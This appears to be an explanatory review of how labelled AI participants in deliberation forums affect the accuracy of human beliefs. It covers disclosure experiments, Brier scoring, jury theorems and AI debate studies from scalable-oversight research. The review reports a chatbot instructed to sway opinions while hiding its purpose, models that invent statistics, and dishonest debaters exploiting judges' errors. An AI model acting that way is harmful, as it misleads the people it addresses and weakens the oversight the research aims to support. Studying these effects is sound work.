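# Labelled AI participants in deliberation forums and the accuracy of human beliefs

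## What an AI participant can do in a forum, and what counts as better reasoning

A labelled AI participant is an AI system that contributes to a discussion among people and is labelled as AI. Most run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write fluent replies on almost any subject. Some argue a case, while others ask questions, check facts, keep the discussion moving or draft a text that everyone can accept. An AI participant can change people's minds or help a group agree without leaving anyone better informed, and many studies measure only the change in opinion or the agreement.

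In a hypothetical example of the difference, a town's online forum has 100 members, who are discussing whether road collisions injured fewer people in the two years after the town lowered its speed limit to 20 miles per hour than in the two years before. Police records show 62 injuries before the change and 48 after, so the correct answer is "yes", but few members have seen the records. Before the discussion, 40 members say "yes" and 60 say "no".

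### Deliberation and debate

*Deliberative Democracy*, the introduction by Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) to the Oxford handbook on the subject, defines deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests" in matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that people who deliberate badly still count as deliberating. Earlier theorists, above all Jürgen Habermas, made consensus the goal. Later theorists mostly gave that up and hold that a discussion can succeed by clarifying what a conflict is about.

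The OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox* is more demanding. It requires people to weigh evidence in search of common ground, and distinguishes this from debate, where the aim is to persuade others and "win". In the town forum, a debater who has picked "no" succeeds when the 60 become 70, whereas a member who is deliberating can succeed by switching sides.

An AI that argues to win is not automatically out of place in a deliberative forum, though much depends on who answers it. The argumentation theorist Walton separates each participant's goal from the goal of the exchange as a whole. In what he calls a persuasion dialogue, each party tries to win the other over, while the dialogue itself serves to resolve or clarify an issue. Courtrooms rest on the same idea. Research on students gives some reason for caution, however. According to Felton and Crowell, it suggests that adolescents and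 young adults learn more from arguing toward consensus than from arguing to persuade.

### Six roles

| Role | What the AI does | Sample contribution in the town forum |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Argues for one answer, usually one that its operator chose | "Three people ended up in hospital on Mill Road last winter alone. That is not what a safer town looks like." |
| Opponent | Argues against the view that members hold or are settling on | "Most of you lean toward 'no'. The best case for 'yes' is that slower cars do less damage, so injuries can fall even if minor bumps don't." |
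| Questioner | Asks for reasons and probes assumptions without taking a side | "You say the roads feel no safer. Would you notice if injuries had dropped by a fifth?" |
| Facilitator | Summarises, draws in quiet members, keeps order | "Eleven people have described near misses and nobody has given a count. Has anyone who hasn't spoken yet seen one?" |
| Fact-checker | Compares claims with sources | "Police records list 62 injuries in the two years before the change and 48 in the two years after." |
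| Drafter | Writes a group statement, a text that members might jointly endorse | "We disagree about whether the limit has worked, but we all want the council to publish injury figures every year." |

The advocate's statement could be entirely true and still mislead. The drafter's statement could collect all 100 signatures and still leave 60 people as wrong as they were. Only the fact-checker gives members the answer, which they may or may not believe.

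Actual systems mix these roles. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a facilitator for three-person groups choosing among job candidates in a hidden-profile task, which a group can solve only if members share facts that each holds alone. Whenever someone posted a message, OpenAI's model GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three interventions would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message arguing against the view the group was settling on. If the highest score passed 70, GPT-5 wrote that message. It was not given the candidates' qualities or told which candidate was right, so any gain in accuracy had to come from information the members already had.

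*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work of opposing and questioning among four AI characters. The "Socratic" one questions starting points, the "Cynical" one rebuts, the "Eclectic" one offers alternatives and the "Aristotelian" one points out fallacies. In one sample dialogue, a child wants a new phone because all their friends have one, and the Aristotelian character identifies this as an appeal to popularity. The paper has no data on whether anyone reasons better after such conversations. Designers also ask an opponent to steelman, which means stating the strongest version of a view one does not hold or is arguing against, as the opponent in the table does for "yes".

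*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes, for a survey experiment, twelve tasks that AI or human moderators might do, including fact-checking, translating, picking discussion topics and selecting participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes more limited versions of two AI roles. A human facilitator would edit the AI's draft statements before anyone else sees them, and members would challenge one another's factual claims in a side discussion while an AI helps them find sources.

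People who design forums disagree about how much AI should do in them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to summarise, translate, moderate and help people express their views, but they count pressure toward particular conclusions as a violation of citizens' autonomy, which would rule out an AI advocate. The platform in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) is more cautious still. Its AI produces live transcripts, estimates how toxic or relevant a contribution is and tracks which arguments have been discussed most, and the operators require a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live talk. Musi and colleagues, by contrast, want AI that argues with its users, although they too say it should not push a decision. Accuracy data would settle only part of these disputes, because they are mostly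 about who should do the thinking in a democracy.

### What members know about the AI

A forum's operators can tell members nothing about the AI, tell them that it is an AI (identity disclosure), or also tell them what it has been instructed to achieve and how (intent disclosure). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested all three in an experiment with 1,500 British adults, who each talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The first group saw only a chat window. The second saw a card for at least ten seconds saying that they would be talking with an AI chatbot, not a person, and then a banner repeating this throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with the added statement "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", along with the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions, and a note that these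 included not revealing its purpose.

In the town forum, the equivalents would be an AI advocate posting under an ordinary username, the same account with an "AI" badge (identity disclosure), and the account with the badge plus a line such as "instructed to argue that the speed limit has not reduced injuries" (intent disclosure). Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required roughly identity disclosure from chatbot providers since 2 August 2026. In the experiment, identity disclosure made practically no difference to how far people's views moved, while intent disclosure cut the movement by about half.

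Leaving an AI unlabelled does not always fool people. In the unlabelled group, 98 to 99% worked out that they had talked to an AI, though this would presumably be harder in a busy forum with short posts. Disclosing intent also depends on an honest operator, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Five outcomes

Belief accuracy is how close people's answers or stated probabilities are to a truth that someone can check. The simplest measure in the forum is the number of members who are right, which is 40 at the start.

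The persuasion effect is how far people move toward the position argued for, whether or not it is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured it by asking people to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Their unlabelled chatbot moved people 12.6 points. This measure does not show whether that shift was an improvement, or whether the resistance produced by disclosing the chatbot's intent was one.

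Agreement is how many members end up giving the same answer or endorsing the same text, and it is not easy to count. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, scored 100 human groups that had discussed a Wason problem, a logic puzzle with a known solution. The share that reached full consensus ranged from 24% to 57% depending on the scoring rule, partly because about a fifth of the participants never posted. When language models replayed the same discussions, they agreed far more often than the people had, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right. Some measures combine agreement with accuracy. Córdova and colleagues count a group as accurate only if all three members choose the right candidate, so a group with two right and one wrong counts as a failure, and anything that makes groups more unanimous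 can raise the score.

A discourse quality score measures how well people conduct a discussion. *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) lists three usual dimensions: rationality (people exchange arguments), civility, and reciprocity (they listen and respond). Participants in a forum could score well on all three and still be wrong about crime, for example, because nobody looked up the police records.

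Variety of views is the range of opinions, arguments or wordings in a group, and a fall in it is called homogenization. Whether a fall is bad depends on what disappears. No one should mind if all 100 members learn the injury count and give the same answer, but they should mind if the group loses an argument that no one ever rebutted.

### Scoring degrees of belief

Counting right answers treats a member who is barely leaning toward "no" the same as one who would bet the house on it. The usual remedy is the Brier score, from the meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Each person states a probability p that the answer is "yes". Let o be 1 if the answer really is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The score is (p − o)², averaged over people or questions, and lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, so it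 runs from 0 to 2. The version most people use now is half that and runs from 0 to 1.)

Suppose every member of the town forum is 80% sure of their own answer. The 40 who are right put "yes" at 0.8 and score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each. The 60 who are wrong put it at 0.2 and score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 each. The average is (40 × 0.04 + 60 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.40. If everyone had said 50%, the average would have been 0.25.

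Overstating confidence worsens a member's expected score. A member who believes "yes" is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty, where lower is better.

The score also reflects calibration, the match between confidence and success. When people are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. Only 40% of the forum's were, which is gross overconfidence, though a proper test needs many questions because a single rumour can mislead sixty people at once. Calibration is not enough by itself. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but not much use, scoring 0.42 on Brier's scale, while the actual forecasts scored a better 0.19.

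The outcomes can now come apart in numbers. Members stay 80% sure of whatever they believe, except in the last row.

| What happens in the forum | Members who are right | Size of the larger camp | Members won over | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 40 | 60 | – | 0.40 |
| An AI advocate for "no" wins over 15 | 25 | 75 | 15 | 0.49 |
| An AI advocate for "yes" wins over 15 | 55 | 55 | 15 | 0.31 |
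| An AI questioner brings the 60 who are wrong down from 80% sure to 60% | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.23 |

The advocate for "no" persuades members and increases agreement, but accuracy falls. The advocate for "yes" is exactly as persuasive, but accuracy rises and the larger camp shrinks from 60 to 55. Which advocate a forum should expect to do better depends on whether true arguments persuade listeners more than false ones. The questioner changes nobody's answer, so a study that counted only right answers would show no effect, even though members' beliefs move much closer to the truth.

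In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether COVID-19 claims were true more accurately after a debate between two AIs, but not after advice from one. They judged the claims before and after three rounds of exchange with AI. In the consultancy condition, a single AI argued for an answer that was correct half the time. In the debate condition, two AIs argued for opposite answers and the person decided. Consultancy changed 35 to 38% of answers, depending on people's prior views of the pandemic, compared with 24 to 28% for debate. But the share of correct judgments fell from 61.4% to 60.0% under consultancy and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% under debate. The final Brier scores, where lower is better and answering "50%" to every claim would score 0.25, were 0.335 for consultancy and 0.231 for debate.

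### Facts and values

All of this works because the police have a count. No record settles whether the town *should* keep the speed limit, and most public forums exist to answer questions like this. The DECIDERS Project at the University of Michigan quotes Blacksher and colleagues (2012), who write that public deliberation "seeks to determine what ought to be done". They also call for participants to have balanced, factual information, since views about what to do depend on beliefs about the facts.

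Researchers can score only the factual beliefs behind a member's vote. In the dispute over the speed limit, these include whether injuries fell and how many minutes the limit adds to a drive across town. Whether the limit caused the fall is also a factual question, but much harder to check. How many minutes of driving an avoided injury is worth is a value judgment, so two members who are right about every fact may still vote differently. Scoring factual beliefs can also miss selective omissions. An advocate for the limit could teach everyone the correct injury figures and never mention journey times, which would raise measured accuracy while tilting the vote.

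When a question has no answer key, researchers use substitute measures. They count how many people endorse a group statement, score the quality of the discourse, or ask participants what they thought of the process. Participants' opinions of the process are a weak measure. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people discussed how to divide real money among charities. Participants consistently preferred having an AI facilitator and gave inclusiveness as their main reason, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, and agreement did not significantly improve.

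*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt presents a more ambitious substitute, DeliberationBench, which compares the opinion shifts caused by AI conversations with those recorded in four deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups and questions experts, and the organisers record opinions before and after. More than 4,000 Americans talked with one of six leading models, and those who discussed the polls' topics tended to shift in the same direction as the polls' participants. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. The polls on US policy had also narrowed the spread of opinion and the gap between parties, but the AI conversations did neither.

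The comparison depends on assuming that opinion changes in a deliberative poll come mostly from good influences such as new information and reflection. Even if they do, a model could move people in the same direction with faulty arguments or incomplete information. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leads people to believe true things.

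## Theory: when an added voice should make listeners more accurate

An AI advocate can correct a forum member's wrong answer to a factual question or persuade a member to abandon a right one. Which happens more often depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the share of listeners who are already right, *s* the chance that the AI argues for the truth, *a* the chance that a true argument corrects a listener who is wrong, and *b* the chance that a false argument misleads a listener who is right.

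### The accuracy condition

When the AI argues for the truth, only the listeners who are wrong can gain. They make up a share of 1 − *q*, and a fraction *a* of them change their answer, so the share who are right rises by *a*·(1 − *q*). When the AI argues for the false answer, the share who are right falls by *b*·*q*. Weighting each case by its probability gives

expected change in the share who are right = *s*·*a*·(1 − *q*) − (1 − *s*)·*b*·*q*

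Suppose that 50 of a forum's 100 members are right and that *a* = *b* = 0.2, so an argument persuades a fifth of the members who disagree with it, whether or not it is true. If the operator picks the AI's side by tossing a coin, *s* is 0.5 and the AI changes ten minds each time, but the expected change is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. If the AI argues for the truth nine times out of ten, the expected change is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, or eight more members who are right on average.

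| How often the AI argues for the truth | Expected change in members who are right, *a* = *b* = 0.2 | The same, *a* = *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +8 | +16 |

Doubling the AI's persuasive power doubles both the expected gains and the expected losses in accuracy. Even an AI that is usually right does more damage when it is wrong, misleading 20 members instead of 10.

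When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula simplifies to *a*·(*s* − *q*), so the AI helps only if it argues for the truth more often than its listeners are already right. An AI that argues for the truth 70% of the time would help a forum in which 50% of members are right and harm one in which 80% are. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy condition, the AI argued for the truth less often than its listeners were already right, and their accuracy did fall slightly.

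An AI can do better than this if true arguments are more persuasive than false ones. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, even the coin-tossing AI adds five correct answers per hundred members. A label can improve the balance of benefit to harm only if it makes people more suspicious of false arguments than of true ones. Disclosing a chatbot's intent roughly halved its persuasion effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but a label that halves both *a* and *b* also halves the benefit of a mostly truthful AI, along with the harm from a mostly false one.

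Like any count of right answers, the formula ignores changes in confidence. It also assumes that nobody answers the AI back.

### Two opposed advocates

If two AIs argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is always right. Let *A* be the chance that a wrong listener who hears both sides switches to the truth, and *B* the chance that a right listener who hears both switches away from it. The expected change is now *A*·(1 − *q*) − *B*·*q*. This expression does not contain *s*, so it no longer matters whether the operator picked the right side. The outcome depends instead on whether the truth has an advantage when people hear both cases.

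The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a long tradition in political and legal thought of believing that competition brings out information. This tradition has shaped press freedom and adversarial courts. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985) examines when the belief holds. In their model, interested parties try to sway a decision maker with verifiable information, which they can withhold but not fabricate.

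In the town forum, where the true answer is that injuries fell, a lone AI advocate for "no" has no reason to mention the police records. A sophisticated listener can still work out the answer by reasoning that the advocate would have posted the figures if they helped its case. Milgrom and Roberts find that such a listener may not need competing advocates. But the listener has to know that the records exist and what the advocate wants. With intent disclosure, the listener knows what the advocate wants, and this is an argument for disclosure separate from any general reduction in persuasion.

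A naive listener needs someone with a motive to post the figures, as an AI advocate for "yes" has. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that, in every possible state of the world, some party wants that state known. When the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition between them can make up for the listener's limited knowledge and scepticism.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers a different reason for having two sides, which concerns the incentive to find evidence. Suppose one investigator is asked for evidence both for and against, and is paid according to the decision that follows. Strong evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the decision unchanged, so an investigator who has found evidence for one side has little reason to look for the other. Two advocates who are each rewarded when their own side prevails will both keep searching.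 *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, extends the analysis to contracts that pay for the information itself, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Language models aren't paid, so this reasoning applies to them only if their training or instructions have the same effect as the reward. An AI instructed to make the best case for one side may well search harder for that case than an AI instructed to be balanced, but the economics doesn't establish that.

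Competition can fail when two AI advocates share an interest. If the council runs both, they could argue fiercely about injuries while neither mentions journey times. Language models can also invent statistics, and unless somebody checks them, the assumption that information is verifiable no longer holds. Milgrom and Roberts warn that competition is generally not enough for unsophisticated or ill-informed listeners when the advocates' interests are not sufficiently opposed.

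Opposed interests also don't help listeners who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose that *A* and *B* are both 0.2. If the forum is evenly split, a debate leaves the number of members who are right unchanged on average. If 80 of the 100 members were right beforehand, it corrects four and misleads 16 on average, so 12 fewer are right afterwards. Staging a debate on a question that most people already get right is therefore risky unless the audience can judge it. The risk is greater if people have a consistent weakness, such as preferring a vivid anecdote to a count, because a skilled debater on the wrong side can exploit it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work in which systematic errors by judges let dishonest debaters win. However, the paper's own human judges became more accurate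 after a debate and not after hearing a single AI.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) give a reason to expect true arguments to have the advantage. Speakers can profit from misleading people, so listeners need a defence, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. Listeners judge how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and check whether a claim fits what they already believe. A speaker whom nobody trusts can still persuade listeners by starting from premises they accept and showing that the conclusion follows. On this theory, human reasoning evolved mainly to produce such arguments and to evaluate other people's.

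The theory would explain why people collect reasons for their own side and overlook its flaws, but are fairly good at finding flaws in someone else's case. After mock jurors had reached a verdict, researchers presented them with a different one, and nearly all the jurors could produce counterarguments. In a study by Petty and Cacioppo, students heard a case for introducing a comprehensive final-year exam. Those the exam would affect responded much more to strong arguments, such as data on what graduate schools look for, than to weak ones, such as a remark by a graduate student.

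The most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many choose the vowel and the even number. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number breaks the rule. About 10% of people solve the task alone, but in one set of experiments groups reached 80%. The transcripts suggest that most people gave up their answer only once someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, rather than simply deferring to the cleverest member. In terms of the formula, *a* is high and *b* is close to zero.

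Anyone can check the argument about the odd card by reasoning alone, but members of the town forum can't work out that way how many injuries the police recorded, so they have to rely on trust. Mercier and Sperber limit the "truth wins" pattern to problems with a demonstrably correct answer and describe the results for group tasks in general as very mixed. Vigilance also does little against a true but misleading statement, such as the one about hospital cases on Mill Road, because it fits everything that members already know.

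The theory suggests that an AI opponent would be most useful in a forum where no person will object, though not that its objections would be right. When members of a group already agree, each adds reasons for the shared view and nobody examines them, so the view hardens. When members disagree, discussion often pulls them closer together. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to people thinking alone, who have no opponent and tend to gather support for what they already believe.

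### Mill and the strongest opponent

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for seeking out opposition in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that even if the received opinion is true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They forget the grounds for it and eventually its meaning, and they tend to give it up at the first plausible objection.

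Mill writes, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He exempts mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, but holds that on most other subjects the truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons. A person who can't answer the other side therefore has no ground for preferring either. He must hear objections from people who believe them and will "do their very utmost for them", not just from his own teachers, who present them together with refutations. If no such people exist, Mill recommends inventing the strongest case that a skilful devil's advocate could make.

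Mill preferred opponents who believe what they argue, and turned to an imagined devil's advocate only when no such opponents exist. An AI steelman is closer to the devil's advocate. Musi and colleagues call it naive to regard language models as human-like arguers. But a model can state an unpopular case well and at any hour, which many forums cannot expect their members to do.

A steelman of a false view can mislead people, because it is meant to be as persuasive as possible, which means a higher *b*. It is especially hard for a devil's advocate to improve accuracy, because an AI that always opposes the majority argues for the truth only when the majority is wrong. Suppose that 70 of 100 members agree, and that majorities like this are right three times out of four. The expected change in the number of right answers is then 70 × (0.25*a* − 0.75*b*), which is positive only if true arguments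 are more than three times as effective as false ones.

Mill considers a version of this objection. His imaginary critic suggests that ordinary people needn't be able to expose an ingenious opponent's fallacies, as long as some expert can. Mill replies that experts cannot answer an objection nobody has stated, and that in practice the public will come across whatever the experts read. This is a good argument for letting people state objections openly. It gives less support to letting an AI post a persuasive case for "no" in a forum where nobody replies for hours, if at all, because the reply has to reach the same people as the objection.

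According to Cardiff University's *Mill and Ideal Theory*, engaging with opponents is plausible advice if we also assume that people generally argue in good faith, support their claims with evidence and keep an open mind. The persuasive chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment would not meet these conditions, because it was instructed to hide its purpose.

Besides accuracy, Mill wanted people to understand why they believe what they believe, and he thought that someone who cannot rebut the other side should suspend judgment. The Brier score shows when that advice would improve accuracy. Suppose that everyone in a forum is 80% sure of their answer and then drops to 50%. The scores of members who were wrong improve from 0.64 to 0.25, and the scores of members who were right worsen from 0.04 to 0.25. The forum's average score improves if fewer than 65% of its members were right, and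 worsens if more were. A member who has seen the police count has reason to think that a clever argument for "no" contains a mistake, even before they can rebut it.

### Several voices and shared errors

A forum could also add several AIs and show members which answer most of them favour. The French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that explains the appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version in which voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

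If five voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. Majority voting reduces accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time, so five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

More voices also produce more visible disagreement, even when each voice is reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A forum member might think this dissent means the experts are divided. Disagreement does sometimes justify more doubt. When 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 85% of the time when the vote is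 eight to six.

Independence is much harder to come by than competence. Voters who have never met can still make the same mistakes, because they have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking. AI systems that learned from similar text are an obvious case. Let *r* be the correlation between any two voices' being right, so that 0 means independence and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. For votes, the equivalent number is

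effective number of voices = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Kish and found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) derives it by comparing variances. If *n* voices are independent, the share that is right has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each voice tends to err with the *n* − 1 others. The formula gives the size of the independent panel that would have this variance.

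Five voices with *r* = 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25. Even at *r* = 0.1, a thousand voices are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. If each of the thousand is right 70% of the time, an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives their majority an accuracy of a little over 90%, whereas the majority would be virtually certain to be right if the voices were independent.

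Suppose five AI voices are each right 70% of the time. On 80% of questions they all repeat the same source, and on the other 20% they answer independently, which makes *r* 0.8. Their majority is right 73% of the time, compared with 70% for one voice and 84% for five independent ones. Correlation weakens unanimity as evidence even more. When all five agree, they are right 71% of the time, compared with 99% for five independent voices.

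Listeners may treat correlated signals as independent, as both individuals and small groups often did in experiments that Sasahara and colleagues cite. Five AI accounts running on the same model could then persuade a forum as much as five separate witnesses would, while contributing little more evidence than one. In the accuracy condition, they would raise *a* and *b* but leave *s* almost unchanged. A label naming the model behind each account would at least let members see that all five use the same one.

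A single AI can create the same problem among the human members by becoming a source they all share. In a forum of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. (Real crowds do worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.) If everyone instead adopts the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, the average member's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because everyone is wrong whenever the AI is.

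## Experiments in which people judge a debate between AIs

Researchers can measure whether the truth has an advantage when people hear both sides. Mathematical proofs about AI debate cannot settle this because they treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. The experiments come mainly from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, where the person who decides is called the "judge".

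### How the experiments work

The researchers start with a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. Carro and colleagues, for example, asked about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The correct answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights weren't viable.

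The judge usually begins by picking an answer and stating how confident they are. Two AIs then argue for opposite answers that the researchers have assigned them. They typically write a short argument in each of three rounds, and from the second round they can attack each other's arguments. In the supersonic debate, one AI pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." At the end the judge answers again, and the researchers compare the share of judges who are right before and after.

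Consultancy replaces the two debaters with one AI that is right half the time, so the judge faces the same even odds.

Judges in a debate know that each speaker has a side to defend, so the format includes something like intent disclosure. It doesn't have to include identity disclosure. Carro and colleagues' debate screen showed which statement each speaker would argue for but called them only "Debater 1" and "Debater 2". None of the experiments below compared labelled AIs with unlabelled ones, so they can't show what effect the label has.

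### Early results and the hidden text

Consultancy and much of the rest of the design come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. With GPT-4 in the same roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is no detectable difference. GPT-4 quoted much less useful evidence than the humans did. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

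A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. In tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy, while making a lone consultant more persuasive lowered it.

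The hidden story gave the judges, who hadn't read it, something to learn. It also supplied evidence that debaters could select but not fake, because software marked which quotations really came from the text. Milgrom and Roberts's model makes a similar assumption. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story. The equivalent in the town forum would be two AIs quoting from the police records while software confirmed each quotation.

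Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with and without a hidden text. They used weaker AI models as stand-ins for human judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When there was a hidden text, judges did best if they could read it themselves.

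### Judges who already have a view

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 because many people have opinions about it to defend, whereas the science fiction readers had none. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and could cite web sources, which included misinformation supporting the false side. Judges could not open the sources but could question the AIs. In the interface, judges first described their experience with tools such as ChatGPT, so most presumably realised they were dealing with AI.

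| Judges' prior views | Consultancy: right before → after | Debate: right before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered accuracy among the mainstream judges and, if anything, raised it among the sceptics. The sceptics' final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy. This difference was not significant according to the paper's text (p = 0.2), although the caption of its main chart gives p < 0.01.

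The consultancy results show that a lone AI can be more persuasive when it is right and still not improve judges' accuracy. When the consultant contradicted judges, it corrected 75% of those who were wrong and misled 51% of those who were right. Because more judges started out right than wrong, it corrected 62 answers in total but changed 71 from right to wrong. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of consultancy sessions.

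The comparison is confounded because every judge did consultancy first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, partly based on how thoughtfully they had engaged. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. These advantages could explain part of the gap in final accuracy, but they don't explain as easily why the same people improved during a debate.

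### The ten-topic experiment

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem of practice by having each person judge only one debate or consultancy. Their experiment, published in October 2026, analysed answers from 507 people recruited online. It covered ten developments in science and technology that most laypeople know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and the 3D printing of human organs. The researchers wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each topic but did not have experts check them.

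Participants first said whether they thought the development had happened at all, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist. Roughly half of those in each arm of the experiment held the correct general belief, a balance that makes it possible to detect harm as well as benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, with at most 100 words per turn, and also played the consultant.

| What people did | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
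|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| The same vote, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

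The main result is that the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Nineteen of them switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it, and the gain remains significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 switched to the correct answer and 18 switched away from it.

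Sixteen points is probably an overestimate. People in the two discussion arms also read a debate and answered again before discussing anything, and their accuracy rose by only 11 and 4 points. The average rise across all three arms is about 10 points, with 58 people moving to the correct answer and 25 moving away from it. Chance would very rarely produce such an imbalance, so the combined results are stronger evidence that accuracy rises after a debate than the headline test alone.

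These counts also give rough values for the two rates that determine whether a debate raises accuracy. About 35% of the people who started out wrong switched to the truth (*A*), and about 16% of those who started out right switched away from it (*B*). If the same rates held in a forum, a debate would raise accuracy when fewer than about 69% of members were already right, and lower it when more were. The same calculation for the mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment gives a threshold of 76%. The rates may well differ on easier questions, where there are fewer plausible arguments for the false side.

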